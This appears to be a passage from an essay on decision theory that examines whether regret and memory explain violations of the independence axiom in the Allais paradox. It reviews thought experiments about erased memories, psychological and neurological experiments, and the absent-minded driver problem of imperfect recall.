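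Machina argues that an agent who violates independence should not treat a risk as irrelevant once it has passed. Suppose an agent had a probability α of reaching a choice between p and q, and would otherwise have received r. On reaching the choice, it should still compare αp + (1 − α)r with αq + (1 − α)r. In the game with the switch, an agent using Buchak's formula would compare values of 0.177 for A and 0.179 for B at 12:05, just as it did before noon, so it would still prefer B and leave the switch there. The economist Brian Hill (2020) also denies that theories without independence conflict with consistency over time. He argues that the standard treatments misstate the consistency condition.

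How plausible this is depends on why the past risk matters. Mom has a good reason to count the first toss, but she could also include it in the outcome, as "Abigail gets the treat after a fair toss". The player at 12:05 has no comparable reason, because the 66% chance of nothing has passed, it was not fair or unfair to anyone, and $24,000 is available for certain. Machina's rule is therefore most convincing where a finer description of the outcomes would also work, but critics who describe outcomes coarsely need it most in the Allais case, where it is least convincing.

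The rule also makes consistency depend on memory. An expected utility maximiser can forget the first die and stay consistent, because its preference between 1A and 1B is the same whatever chance it had of reaching the switch. An agent using Buchak's formula with the earlier figures compares r(s) with 1.05·r(33s/34), where s is that chance, and prefers B only when s is below about 0.65. If it remembers having had a 34% chance, it keeps the switch at B. If it has forgotten the die, it acts as though s were 1 and pays to move the switch to A, so the original money pump works again.

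It is also unclear how far back the agent must remember. It reached noon only by getting through earlier risks, and if those also count, it has to know about them before it can tell which gamble it prefers. Resolute agents have a similar problem, since they must remember their plan or enough about the game to work it out again. So even someone who doesn't count memory as part of the outcome may need memory to act consistently.

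Mom needs a little memory to stop tossing the coin. If she forgets each toss as soon as the coin lands, she still has one treat and two children who, as far as she knows, have not had a chance at it. She tosses again, and neither child ever gets the treat. A note on the fridge recording that Benjamin lost would be enough to stop her.

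## Reasoning about agents who forget the choice

Forgetting keeps Mom from ever finishing her fair procedure, but it could help a gambler who dreads regret. If the gambler will not remember turning down a certain $24,000, winning nothing after gamble 1B may be no worse than winning nothing after 2B, and the independence axiom applies to the two choices again. The third response to the problem builds on this idea and excludes the agent's knowledge of the choice from the outcome, either by ruling that it does not count or by imagining that the agent loses it.

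### Agents outside their own world

The example of the two trips and the laptop comes from kilobug's online post *The VNM independence axiom ignores the value of information* (2013). In the long discussion that followed, one participant answered the axiom's critics by arguing that an outcome in von Neumann and Morgenstern's framework cannot include what the agent knows, how it makes decisions, or what would have happened otherwise. They called agents who satisfy the axioms "Cartesian dualists", after René Descartes, who held that the mind is separate from the physical world. Such an agent has preferences about everything in the world, but its own thinking is not part of that world.

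This was meant to separate two preferences that look alike. A person can prefer honest money to stolen money, because a theft is an event in the world. But the framework excludes a preference for money gained without risk, because whether a decision was risky depends on what the person knew when making it.

Another participant thought this was a lot to give up. People may presumably care about what their loved ones know and feel, and this participant saw no reason why they should not care about their own knowledge and feelings too. The first participant replied that there might be an interesting theorem for agents who care about some of their own internal states, but that there is none if agents may have preferences over all decisions, because any behavior maximizes the utility function that gives 1 to whatever the agent picks and 0 to everything else. The first participant did not believe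 that the theorem describes humans, but still thought humans should not endorse violations of independence.

The ban is broader than the mathematics requires. The theorem accepts any set of outcomes, and the definition of an outcome as everything the agent cares about, which *Money-Pump Arguments* shares, doesn't exclude the agent's mental states. Knowing French could be a prize, since a lottery can offer lessons at any odds. Only knowledge of the choice itself causes trouble, no matter whose knowledge it is. If a gambler's wife would be miserable to learn that he had refused $24,000 and won nothing, it is as hard to make her knowledge of the refusal a prize as it is to make his one. The framework therefore treats the agent and the agent's loved ones alike, which answers the complaint about unequal treatment, but it still leaves out regret and disappointing one's family, which people do care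 about.

The assumption has a mathematical purpose in Nisan's *A fungibility theorem*, a post about an agent with several values, such as its own welfare and the survival of civilisation. A policy is a rule fixing what the agent does in every situation it might meet. The theorem states that if no other policy does better than the agent's on one value without doing worse on another, then the agent's policy maximises some weighted sum of the values. The proof requires that the agent can combine any two policies into a third whose score on each value is a weighted average of theirs. Tossing a coin to choose between the two policies normally achieves this.

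The proof fails if one of the agent's values concerns the coin toss itself. Suppose a parent has one candy and two children, and her value of fairness scores 0 if she simply picks a child and 1 if she tosses a coin. The policies of picking one child and picking the other average 0, but tossing a coin between them scores 1. In the discussion of the post, a reply that appears to be Nisan's removes the problem by assuming "a kind of Cartesian dualism", in which neither the agent nor a single fair coin is part of the world. The agent then cannot have preferences about its own decision procedure. This assumption makes the proof work, but it doesn't give a parent a reason to stop caring about fairness.

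The boundary between agent and world can be less strict. *Agents Over Cartesian World Models* also assumes a boundary, but it distinguishes components that depend on the consequences of an agent's action from components that depend on the agent's own structure, and it describes agents that reason about either. Such a model can represent concerns about how one decides, but a theorem about lotteries over consequences alone does not constrain those concerns.

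### A choice followed by forgetting

Erasing the agent's knowledge of the choice is less arbitrary than ignoring it, because the outcomes then no longer contain that knowledge. The idea first appeared in the 2013 discussion as a parenthetical remark. Kilobug had criticised a standard illustration of independence, in which an agent who prefers an apple to an orange must also prefer a 55% chance of an apple to a 55% chance of an orange if the alternative in both cases is cholera. Someone who wins the apple knows that they nearly caught cholera. If a friend who loved apples had died of the disease, this knowledge might spoil the apple more than it would spoil an orange. Kilobug used this example to argue that awareness of the choice makes every complete outcome different.

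In a reply included in *All of benelliott's Comments + Replies*, benelliott accepted the point with one technical exception. We could imagine outcomes that "removed your memory of there ever having been a choice", though benelliott added that this is not usually the case. Benelliott thus granted that forgetting could make outcomes identical, but not that people should choose as though they were going to forget, or that forgetting proves the independence axiom. In the same comment, benelliott wrote that logic and the axiom alone almost never lead to useful conclusions.

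Another participant in the 2013 discussion suggested using this exception in toy models, where we can pretend the agent's memory is wiped after the choice. The model has four steps.

1. An organiser shows the agent a menu of lotteries.
2. The agent, who understands the options and the odds, chooses one.
3. The organiser erases the agent's memory of the menu and the choice, and destroys all records of them.
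4. The organiser runs the lottery out of sight and delivers the prize without explanation. If the prize is nothing, nothing arrives.

Let (x, k) be the outcome in which the agent receives the material prize x and is left with knowledge k about the menu and the choice. Ordinarily k varies with the menu and with the option chosen. After erasure it is always the same blank, written ∅. If the agent cares only about x and k, we can define v(x) = u(x, ∅), and an expected utility maximiser will value a lottery p at

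Σ p(x)v(x),

whatever menu p came from.

Erasure removes the obstacles to independence that come from such an agent's knowledge of the choice. A prize is now the same outcome in every gamble. The outcomes no longer include a regretted $0, so the theorem no longer requires impossible lotteries that contain it. A gamble's value also no longer depends on the alternatives to it. With the earlier utilities of 0, 1 and 1.05 for $0, $24,000 and $27,000, gamble 1B is worth about 1.019 whether the agent turned down a certain $24,000 or a certain $1.

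In the Allais case, regret disappears from the calculation, because an agent who wins nothing does not know that it refused anything. As in the earlier calculation without regret, 1B is then better than 1A, and 2B is still better than 2A. An agent who chose 1A only to avoid remembering a mistake should switch to 1B if it learns that it will forget the choice. Its new choices, 1B and 2B, satisfy independence when outcomes are described only in terms of money.

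Erasure doesn't help if the missing knowledge concerns something other than the choice. The woman who enjoys a book less without knowing its author still doesn't know the author after she forgets her other options. Erasing only the agent's memory also isn't enough if other people's knowledge matters. The dinner guest who takes the last apple may forget doing so, but the other diners saw her. One participant in the 2013 discussion described a traveller who prefers Ecuador to Iceland but goes to Iceland because spies are watching and could exploit a record of where the traveller likes to go. The spies' records would also have to be erased, so the third step covers all records and, where necessary, other people's memories.

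The model also does not guarantee that the agent will obey the axiom. An agent that follows Buchak's formula, which gives extra weight to the worst results, can choose 1A and 2B even if it will remember nothing, because its choices did not depend on regret. Erasure therefore helps distinguish her view from the view that regret belongs in the outcome. If someone still chooses 1A and 2B when they know they will forget, a dislike of remembering the loss cannot be the reason. They may reject independence, or they may care about something that erasure does not remove.

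### Minding a memory and minding a fact

After the third step, the agent no longer remembers refusing $24,000, but it still refused. Whether this matters depends on whether the agent minds remembering the refusal or having refused, and we can use the prospect of erasing the memory to find out which.

The 2013 discussion contains a good case for this test. A participant preferred $100 they had earned to $100 received as a gift, and preferred the gift to $100 they had stolen. To show that the reason was not concern for the victim, they supposed that the victim thought she had mislaid the money, searched an old coat, and found another $100 she would never have found otherwise. The victim ends up no poorer, but the participant still did not want to be a thief.

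A sceptic doubted that anyone really cares about history. They thought the participant only wanted to remember earning the money rather than stealing it, and wanted other people to remember the same, which are facts about the present. The sceptic suggested that someone who cared about the past would object to living through the theft in a simulation that was then rearranged into a world where they had earned the money, even if nobody could tell the difference. But the sceptic was not sure the example worked, because the person after the rearrangement might not be the same person.

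Erasing a few minutes of memory avoids that difficulty. Suppose a woman can earn $100 with work that she would pay $20 to avoid, or steal it with no effort. Let m be the amount she would pay to avoid remembering a theft, and f the amount she would pay to avoid having committed one. Ordinarily, she works for the money if

f + m > 20.

If she knows that she and everyone else will forget whether she worked or stole, she works only if f > 20. Someone with m = 50 and f = 0 is honest if the choice will be remembered and steals if it will be forgotten, while someone with m = 0 and f = 50 is honest either way. We could measure f separately by making the work harder until she changes her mind.

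The sceptic also argued that everything a person knows about the past is contained in the person's present state, so for any agent who cares about the past, some agent who cares only about the present and future would act in exactly the same way. This may be true, but it does not show that only memories matter. When the woman decides, the theft is still in the future, and she can want to prevent it even though she would later forget it. The participant who had raised the example similarly answered that an undetectable trick could make people act as though they had got what they wanted when they had not.

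The same division applies to regret. Suppose three agents each assign a total disutility of 0.8 to the regret of winning nothing after refusing a certain $24,000, but divide it differently between the memory and the fact.

| Cost of the memory | Cost of the fact | Value of 1B if the agent remembers | Value of 1B if it forgets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.996 | 1.019 |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.996 | 1.010 |
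| 0 | 0.8 | 0.996 | 0.996 |

Gamble 1A is worth 1, which is more than 1B is worth to any of the three agents when they expect to remember the choice. They all choose 1A, so we cannot tell them apart. When they expect to forget, the first two switch to 1B and the third does not. An agent who expects to forget still chooses 1A only if having refused a fortune lowers the value of winning nothing by more than 0.65, apart from any memory of it. Erasing the memory does not solve the problem for the third agent, because winning nothing after refusing a fortune is still a different outcome from simply winning nothing, and the theorem still requires preferences about refusing offers that nobody made.

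We can ask the same question of Alice, the manager who wants to give Bob a larger bonus because she did not recommend him for the new project. Suppose she signs the bonus form this afternoon, the e-mail will be gone by tonight, and after that no one, including Alice, will ever know about the lost opportunity. If she no longer wants to give him the larger bonus, she wanted it to ease her conscience. If she still does, she cares about what happened to Bob, and her preference depends on an option that no one will remember.

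Alice has to answer before she forgets. If she loses the memory first and then sets the bonus, she will probably give Bob the same amount as last year. This would not show that the lost opportunity was unimportant to her, because she would no longer know about it. An agent who cares about a fact it will forget can act on that concern only by making arrangements while it still remembers.

### What forgetting leaves in place and what it takes away

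The organiser erases the agent's memory only after the choice, so the agent knows its options while it decides, and its feelings at that moment count. If a menu causes the same anxiety whichever option the agent takes, the anxiety lowers the value of every option equally and does not affect the decision. But an agent may feel dread only when it gives up the certain $24,000. It feels this dread every time it chooses 1B, not just in the 1 case in 34 when it loses, so the dread needs to lower the value of 1B by only 0.65/34, or about 0.019, to make 1A the better choice. Dread during the decision can therefore have the same effect as a regret 34 times as large that follows only a loss, and erasure does not prevent it. To produce the full Allais pattern, the agent must also feel almost no extra dread when it chooses 2B over 2A, since the gap there is only 0.0065.

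People may feel anxiety or excitement between making a choice and learning its result. A participant in the 2013 discussion defended taking "decision-angst" into account and noted that many people enjoy games of chance. Erasing the memory of the choice ends this suspense, so the model omits something people may reasonably fear or value.

The agent may also dislike losing its memory. If the loss is equally unpleasant after every option, it doesn't affect the choice. If the agent instead dislikes finding $27,000 on the table with no explanation, perhaps because the money might be stolen, that dislike lowers the utility of the prize itself. An organiser can still offer unexplained money at any odds, so independence applies, but the utilities we learn from such choices are those of unexplained money and may differ from those of ordinary winnings. Other agents would welcome the erasure. Suppose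 regret would lower an agent's utility by 1, but only if it remembered the choice. It would normally take 1A, which has a utility of 1. If it could take 1B and forget, its expected utility would be about 1.019, so it should be willing to give up as much as 0.019 in utility for the erasure.

Forgetting also causes a more practical loss for the travellers who wanted time to prepare. In the earlier example, without preparation, Ecuador was worth 7, the laptop 6 and Iceland 2. These values apply if the agent forgets that a trip may be coming and makes no arrangements. An even chance of Ecuador or the laptop is then worth 6.5, and an even chance of Ecuador or Iceland is worth 4.5. The agent chooses the first gamble, as independence requires for someone who prefers the laptop to Iceland. Forgetting makes the choices fit the coarse description by removing the agent's best plan. An agent who remembers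 can choose the second gamble and prepare for a trip, which gives an expected utility of 7.5.

This loss is related to the statistician I. J. Good's theorem that it is always rational to gather reliable information before a decision if doing so costs nothing. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, argue that this may be false, and that the better advice is to make one's act depend on the answer to a question. Looking first is then rational only when it makes the act depend on the answer. By this standard, knowing that a trip is certain is useful to the traveller because preparing can depend on it, and the knowledge becomes useless once the traveller forgets it. In such a case, it is better to include the preparations in the prizes, as benelliott did, than to erase the knowledge that made them possible.

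### From agents who forget to agents who remember

The theorem for forgetful agents determines u(x, ∅), the utility of receiving prize x without any knowledge of the choice. It puts no condition on u(x, k) when k includes the knowledge of having refused a fortune. Two people who choose identically whenever they expect to forget could therefore make opposite choices when they expect to remember. So proving that someone would choose 1B if their memory of the choice were going to be erased doesn't show that they are mistaken to prefer 1A when they will remember.

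One argument for carrying the result over is that memory usually makes little difference. In the 2013 discussion, benelliott suggested a rule of thumb: once an agent has decided and learned which prize it won, the other possible prizes usually no longer matter, though decisions made during a long wait should count. But in the first Allais choice, the forgetful agent's expected utilities for the two options differ by only about 0.019, so memory could reverse their order by shifting each by as little as 0.01 in opposite directions. The argument is therefore weakest in the close cases that caused the dispute.

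A second argument is that a rational agent should disregard regret. Kilobug granted that it might be irrational to regret a rational decision, but pointed out that an agent must still deal with other people's reactions, which can harm it whether or not they are rational. Even for private regret, the argument, like Broome's rule, depends on a judgement about which feelings are reasonable. The memory experiment shows which choices depend on that judgement, but not which feelings are reasonable.

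For agents who care about memories and not facts, though, the theorem itself can be extended. The earlier difficulty was that nobody could offer a coin toss between $24,000 and the regretted $0 without also offering a certain $24,000. An organiser who can erase memories might also be able to implant them, and could then offer only the toss and leave the loser with nothing and a false memory of having refused a fortune. An agent who cares only about the memory would find this as bad as the real thing, so its choices could reveal how bad the regretted $0 is. With such power over memory, the organiser could offer every lottery over pairs of prizes and memories, and the theorem would apply to agents who will remember something as well as to those who will not. An agent who cares about the fact would judge a false memory of refusing differently from a real refusal.

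All of this assumes that the agent makes one choice and never faces another like it. Suppose the organiser puts the agent in a room with a left and a right button on Monday, erases its memory of the visit, and brings it back to an identical room on Tuesday. The agent knows the rules and receives $100 only if it presses a different button each day. If it could remember Monday, it would always win. If it forgets and follows a fixed rule, such as pressing left, it presses the same button twice and gets nothing. It can win half the time by tossing a fresh coin on each visit, but it would never win by tossing one coin in advance to choose the button for both days.

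The agent in this room knows what it wants and what the buttons do, but not whether it is making the first choice or the second. The driver in the absent-minded driver problem, described in *Decisions are not about changing the world*, is in the same position. He reaches an intersection and cannot tell whether he has already passed one just like it.

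## Whether regret and memory explain the violations

Experimenters cannot erase a person's memory of a choice on demand, but they can study people whose brain damage has destroyed their memory or weakened their capacity for regret. They can also control what people learn about the options they turned down. If regret explains the violations, describing the outcomes in more detail removes most real conflicts with the independence axiom. Otherwise, many people would still violate the axiom even if they forgot every choice they made.

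The economists Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden published a theory of regret in 1982, the same year David Bell published his. In their theory, people enjoy a result less if another choice would have turned out better, and more if it would have turned out worse. They predicted that anyone who felt neither regret nor its opposite, rejoicing, would obey all the conventional axioms.

### Patients with damaged memories

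K.C. suffered brain damage in a motorcycle accident at the age of 30. Afterwards he could not remember any event from his own life and was almost as unable to imagine one in his future, though his general knowledge survived fairly well. When a psychologist asked what he would be doing the next day, he did not know and called his state of mind "blank". In *An Allais Paradox Without Mental Time Travel*, Craver, Cova and colleagues (2014) reasoned that K.C. should not violate independence if such violations come from imagining future regret.

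K.C., then aged 61, and 12 healthy people chose between imaginary investments. One choice was between $10,000 for certain and a 90% chance of $15,000. The matching choice divided both chances by ten, so it was between a 10% chance of $10,000 and a 9% chance of $15,000. There were six such pairs of choices for gains and six for losses, and K.C. made all the choices on two occasions.

| Chose the more probable gain | K.C. | Healthy controls |
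|---|---|---|
| When the chances were high | 91.7% | 83.3% |
| When the chances were low | 50.0% | 41.7% |

The fall was almost the same for K.C. as for the controls. With losses, both he and the controls preferred to gamble when a loss was likely. This preference weakened when a loss was unlikely, by 50 percentage points for K.C. and 36 for the controls.

K.C., who formed almost no new memories of events, is the closest real counterpart to the agent who forgets the choice. He also said that he did not picture himself losing the money and that he just "goes for the money". But his instructions were only to imagine that a broker was offering him two investments, not to consider that he would forget his answer, so he may have chosen as though he would remember it.

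He also understood regret, which he defined as "something you wish you hadn't done", and said he would be angry at himself if he gambled away money his mother had given him for clothes. He could therefore have avoided regret because he knew it was unpleasant, without imagining how it would feel. Craver and colleagues accept that this kind of anticipation might explain his choices. The evidence also comes from one man choosing between imaginary sums, and his percentages for gains rest on only 12 choices of each kind, so the study could have detected only a large difference from the controls.

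A second study supports the finding about memory but complicates the one about regret. In *Behavioral variant frontotemporal dementia patients do not succumb to the Allais paradox*, Bertoux, Cova and colleagues (2014) gave the same task to 13 people with Alzheimer's disease, who had poor memory for events, and 14 with a form of dementia that damages the frontal lobes and impairs emotion. The Alzheimer's patients violated independence about as often as healthy people, and the frontal patients violated it much less often. The healthy controls had the same average age, schooling and test scores as those in the K.C. study and took the riskier gain equally often. They are almost certainly the same 12 people, so the two studies are not fully independent.

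The frontal patients seemed to feel regret, so they fit the regret theory less well than if they had felt none. In a separate task, participants chose between two gambles, saw what both had paid, and rated their satisfaction. The frontal patients' ratings depended on what the refused gamble had paid about as much as everyone else's did. Bertoux and colleagues suggest that these patients may feel regret without anticipating it, or may report the regret they know people are supposed to feel.

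The patients with frontal damage may instead have chosen more haphazardly. They took the riskier option in 6.4 of 12 choices between gains and 6.2 of 12 between losses, close to the 6 expected from tossing a coin. But when one gain was plainly better than the other, they chose it 75% of the time, about as often as the other two groups. With losses, they chose the plainly better option only 61% of the time, compared with 74% for the controls and 81% for the Alzheimer's patients, though this difference was not statistically significant. Frontal damage therefore seems to reduce the violations, but the reasons may or may not involve regret.

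### Finding out about the refused option

A 2004 experiment provides clearer evidence that some patients lack regret. In *The Involvement of the Orbitofrontal Cortex in the Experience of Regret*, Camille, Coricelli and colleagues tested 18 healthy people and five patients with damage to the orbitofrontal cortex, an area at the front of the brain that helps evaluate rewards. Participants chose one of two spinning wheels and won or lost 50 or 200 French francs. In some rounds they saw only their own wheel's result, and in others they saw both.

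Healthy people who had won 50 francs were unhappy if the other wheel would have paid 200. The patients liked winning and disliked losing, but the other wheel's result did not affect their feelings. Their choices followed expected value alone, while healthy people avoided wheels that they might regret choosing. The healthy group gained 367 francs on average, and the patients lost 110. The experimenters had arranged for the wheel with the higher expected value to win less often, so this result does not show that regret generally increases winnings.

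So regret can affect choices, at least when people repeatedly see what they missed. This experiment did not address whether regret causes violations of independence, because it offered no certain prize on either wheel and included no pairs of choices to which the axiom applied.

If regret depends on what people know, the prospect of feedback should change their choices. Battigalli, Dufwenberg and Lin (2026), in *Regret in Games*, define regret by comparing what a player gets with what the player believes another choice would have brought. Under this definition, someone who will never find out what they missed has less regret to fear. Humphrey (2004) named this version of the theory in *Feedback-conditional regret theory and testing regret-aversion in risky choice*.

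In *Consequences of regret aversion*, Zeelenberg, Beattie and colleagues (1996) tested the idea on 76 students in Amsterdam. Each student chose between a risky gamble and a safer one, and would learn the result of the gamble they chose. Whatever they chose, some would also learn the result of the risky gamble, and others the result of the safer one. More students chose the risky gamble in the group that would always learn its result. The theory predicts this, because students in that group who chose the safer gamble would still find out what they had missed. Inman and Zeelenberg later found a similar effect among consumers.

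But a much larger study did not reproduce the original result. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (Dhanda, Ziano and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiment with 441 people recruited online. About 79% chose the safe gamble, and the small differences between the feedback groups were consistent with chance.

One weakness is that the gambles were poorly matched. The risky one offered a 35% chance of $75, and participants had to name the prize that would make a 65% chance of winning equally attractive. They named about $51 on average, which gave the safe gamble an expected value of about $33, against $26 for the risky one. With the safe gamble so clearly favoured, feedback could change few choices. However, the Amsterdam students had also rated the safe gamble as more attractive, and their choices still varied with feedback.

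*Different Attentional Patterns for Regret and Disappointment*, an eye-tracking experiment, found that anticipated regret helped to predict participants' choices, especially when the gambles had similar expected values. But its influence did not differ significantly between rounds with and without feedback on the refused gamble. Regret may therefore change people's choices when they find the options almost equally attractive, as many people do in the Allais problem.

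Feedback experiments can test the general mechanism, but they cannot remove regret from the first Allais choice, because anyone who refuses a certain $24,000 knows what they would have received. Experimenters can only vary whether a person who loses 2B finds out that 2A would have won. As in the earlier calculation with coloured balls, finding out should make the two choices more alike. Leonard Savage's presentation of the gambles as lottery tickets comes close to providing this feedback.

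| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice, safe | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| First choice, risky | 0 | 5,000 | 1,000 |
| Second choice, safe | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Second choice, risky | 0 | 5,000 | 0 |

Tickets 12 to 100 pay the same whichever option a person takes, so they give no cause for regret. Tickets 1 to 11 pay the same in the second choice as in the first. In Loomes and Sugden's theory, regret depends only on the two prizes attached to the ticket drawn, so a person should choose the safe option both times or the risky option both times. *Allais from Experience* (Harman and Gonzalez, 2015) reports that earlier researchers found the table reduced inconsistent choices from 60% to 40%. Some of the remaining 40% must be careless answers. The rest need another explanation, such as a special dislike of having refused a certain prize, which a person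 would feel only in the first choice, if ticket 1 were drawn.

### When the violations appear

The violations are less regular than textbooks suggest. Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko (2022), in *On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox*, call the common consequence effect "a fragile empirical finding". Of the 81 experiments they analysed, 38 showed the usual pattern, 27 showed no systematic violation, and 16 showed the reverse, in which people take the risk when a sure prize is available and play safe when it is not. The common ratio effect is somewhat more robust. Blavatskyy and colleagues reviewed 143 designs and found the usual pattern in 85 and the reverse in 15.

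People show the usual pattern much more often when the prizes are large. In a large Dutch survey by Steffen Huck and Wieland Müller, 34% of people showed it when the top prize was an imaginary sum worth over $5 million. When the top prize was about $28, 15% showed it with imaginary money and 19% with real money. This fits the regret theory reasonably well, because missing out on a fortune should hurt more than missing out on $28.

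Splitting a gamble into stages also changes how people choose. In John Conlisk's 1989 experiments, 44% of participants showed the usual pattern and 7% the reverse when he presented the gambles in the ordinary way. When he split them into stages, the figures were 11% and 17%. Regret could explain this as well. Someone who gets through an early stage and then loses can see that the safe option would have paid, so both choices now carry a similar risk of regret.

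The reversed pattern is much harder for the regret theory to explain. In one experiment with real money, which Blavatskyy and colleagues include in their tables, 56% of 155 participants showed the reversed pattern and only 3% showed the usual one. That 56% gave up a certain prize for a gamble with a 25% chance of nothing, but when both options were gambles, they chose the safer one. A person who dreads refusing sure money should do the opposite. The reversal is most likely when the risky option adds about as much chance of winning nothing as of winning the top prize. In Allais's own gambles, the risky option adds ten times as much chance of winning the top prize as of winning nothing.

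Experience with the gambles also affects people's choices. Harman and Gonzalez had 100 people choose between written descriptions of the gambles, and 58% took the safe option in the first choice but only 11% in the second. When the same people instead learned about the gambles by repeatedly clicking two unmarked buttons and seeing what they won, the difference between the two choices disappeared for the group as a whole. Individuals were inconsistent about as often as with the written descriptions, but their inconsistencies in the two directions cancelled out.

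Stecher and co-authors (2020) propose the simpler explanation that people dislike receiving nothing. This dislike must attach to any gamble that might pay nothing, as 1B might and 1A cannot. A very low utility for $0 would not be enough, because the Allais choices contradict expected utility theory whatever utilities the prizes have. Forgetting the refused option would not remove the dislike, because the dislike concerns the gamble a person takes.

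### Whether people stand by their choices

Another way to find out why people violate an axiom is to show it to them and let them reconsider. In a 2022 experiment by Kirby Nielsen and John Rehbeck, between 82% and 90% of participants endorsed each of the standard axioms. When their choices conflicted with an axiom they had endorsed, nearly four times as many people changed their choices as withdrew their endorsement, which suggests that most violations are mistakes.

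Critics replied that the experiment was biased towards the axioms. Nielsen and Rehbeck had presented the axioms alongside nonsensical rules, which made the axioms look good by comparison, and had told participants who violated an axiom that their choices were "inconsistent" with it. They had also let people revise their choices only if they had endorsed an axiom before violating it, which left out anyone who had rejected it from the start.

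Herweg and colleagues changed these features in the experiment where they found about 70% of clear-cut violations to be intentional. They dropped the nonsensical rules, called the axioms "choice assistants", and let everyone revise. One of their four axioms, branch independence, closely matches the Allais case. Under this axiom, if two lotteries share the same chance of the same prize, replacing that prize with another in both should not change which lottery a person prefers. Only 40% of participants endorsed it at first, compared with 83% for the rule of taking a lottery with better chances all round.

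Of the 237 people in the main experiment, 95 violated branch independence at least once. The researchers classed 58 people as violating it intentionally, meaning that they kept violating it after a chance to revise and declined to endorse it. They classed only six as making mistakes, meaning that they changed their choices to fit the axiom and endorsed it. Excluding everyone who had not endorsed the axiom at the start reduces the intentional share of these two groups from 91% to 63%, and the difference between intentional violations and mistakes is then no longer statistically significant. Participant selection therefore accounts for part of the disagreement with Nielsen and Rehbeck.

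The same experiment gives some evidence that regret does not explain the violations of branch independence. The 237 participants could see what both lotteries would pay for each number drawn, so they could see what they might miss by choosing one over the other. Another 112 saw only each lottery's prizes and probabilities. If regret caused the violations, they should have been less common in the second group, but 47% of that group violated the axiom, compared with 40% of the first.

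The evidence suggests that regret influences some choices but does not cause most violations of independence. Adding regret to the outcomes would therefore misdescribe many of the people it was meant to defend, and erasing their memories would probably not make them obey the axiom. The evidence is weaker for people who mind having refused a fortune, whether or not they remember it, because none of these experiments separates that concern from a dislike of risk near certainty.

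Experiments of this kind can show why people choose 1A and 2B, but not whether they should. If someone does so out of regret, we still need to decide whether regret is reasonable to care about. If someone stands by the choice after studying the axiom, it was not a slip by their own standards. But people can defend a bad argument for years, and they can also abandon a sensible preference because an experimenter's rule sounds authoritative. Even if everyone rejected independence on reflection, the player at the switch could still lose two cents and get nothing in return.

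## Agents who cannot tell which choice they are facing

The agent who visits the room with two buttons on Monday and again on Tuesday faces a problem of imperfect recall, the economists' term for any decision problem in which the agent forgets something it once knew or did. In the room, the agent cannot tell which day it is. "Today is Tuesday" is a self-locating belief, a belief about who, where or when one is rather than about which possible world is actual.

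Expected utility theory assumes that only one of the possible results will occur, but the Monday and Tuesday visits both occur. So it is not obvious that the agent can value each visit separately and weight it by the probability of being there, or that the independence axiom applies to such probabilities.

### The absent-minded driver

Piccione and Rubinstein's *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (1997) describes a man in a bar who is planning his drive home. The first highway exit leads to a dangerous area, worth 0 to him, and the second leads home, worth 4. If he passes both, he will spend the night at a motel, worth 1. The exits look alike, and when he reaches one he will not remember whether he has already passed another, so his plan must be the same for both.

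Suppose first that he cannot randomise. Exiting gives him 0 and continuing gives him 1, so he plans to continue. But when he reaches a junction, he knows that his plan takes him through two, and he gives each a probability of 1/2. Exiting now seems worth (0 + 4)/2 = 2, which is more than the 1 he would get at the motel. He has learned nothing new and his preferences are the same, yet he wants to change his plan. If he then realises that he would have exited at the first junction for the same reason, he must conclude that this is the first junction and that he should continue after all.

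Randomising helps him but does not remove the conflict. Suppose he continues with probability p, using a fresh random draw at each junction. Judged ex ante, from the bar and with the probabilities he holds there, the trip is worth

4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p².

This is highest when 4 − 6p = 0, so he should continue with probability 2/3, for an expected value of 4/3. Tossing a fair coin each time would give him 1.25, which is still more than either definite plan. This does not violate independence because, as in the room with two buttons, tossing afresh on each occasion is different from tossing once in advance. Only fresh tosses can take him home, so they are not a mixture of the two definite plans.

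If he follows the best plan, he reaches the second junction on two trips out of three. Over many trips, three fifths of the junctions he meets are therefore first junctions, so at any junction he should have a credence of 3/5 that it is the first. Suppose he now reconsiders and looks for the best single probability to use from here on. If this is the first junction, the rest of the trip is worth 4p − 3p², as before. If it is the second, it is worth 4(1 − p) + p = 4 − 3p. The average is

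(3/5)(4p − 3p²) + (2/5)(4 − 3p) = 1.6 + 1.2p − 1.8p²,

which is highest at p = 1/3. The change seems to raise his prospects from 1.6 to 1.8. But a driver who reasons like this will do so at every junction, and continuing with probability 1/3 gives him an average of only 1 per trip.

He could also notice that his credence should change with his policy. If he continues with probability 1/3, he should be 3/4 sure that he is at the first junction, and the same calculation then recommends continuing with probability 1/2. The calculation recommends the probability he already uses only when that probability is 4/9. Piccione and Rubinstein identify this as the one time-consistent policy, meaning that the driver never wants to revise it on the road. Its expected payoff is about 1.19, which is lower than that of the original plan or of tossing a fair coin.

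People often have good reasons to abandon a plan. In *Shangri La Variations*, Schwarz imagines a traveller who will toss a coin to choose between a mountain path and a sea path, and who will forget which she took when she passes through a gate. She can decide in advance how confident to be afterwards about which path she took. Before the toss, the most accurate plan is to end up undecided between the two. Once she is in the mountains, she would rather plan to end up certain that she came that way. She has changed her mind because she has seen how the coin landed. The driver's change of mind can't be explained this way, since he knew in the bar that he would reach a junction.

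Piccione and Rubinstein suggest that the driver's mistake may be to apply expected utility to these beliefs at all. In Savage's theory, a state of the world does not depend on what the agent does. Whether the driver is at the second junction depends on what he did at the first, and therefore on the policy he is evaluating.

### Varying only the present action

Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, denied that there was any paradox. On their view, a driver at a junction can decide only what to do at that junction. He expects to reason the same way at the other one, but he cannot control what he does there. So he should treat his behaviour at the other junction as fixed and ask whether he could do better by acting differently at the one where he is.

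Let q be the probability that he continues at the other junction, and p the probability that he continues at this one. If this is the first junction, the trip is worth p(4 − 3q), because he must continue here to get anything. If this is the second, it is worth 4 − 3p. His credences are 1/(1 + q) and q/(1 + q), so the expected payoff is

[p(4 − 3q) + q(4 − 3p)] / (1 + q).

As p increases, this changes at the rate (4 − 6q)/(1 + q). Arbital's *Absent-Minded Driver dilemma* uses the same calculation. If q is below 2/3, he should continue for certain, and if it is above 2/3, he should exit for certain. Neither answer can be right for someone who will do the same at both junctions. At q = 2/3, continuing and exiting are each worth 1.6, so he has no reason to depart from the plan he made in the bar.

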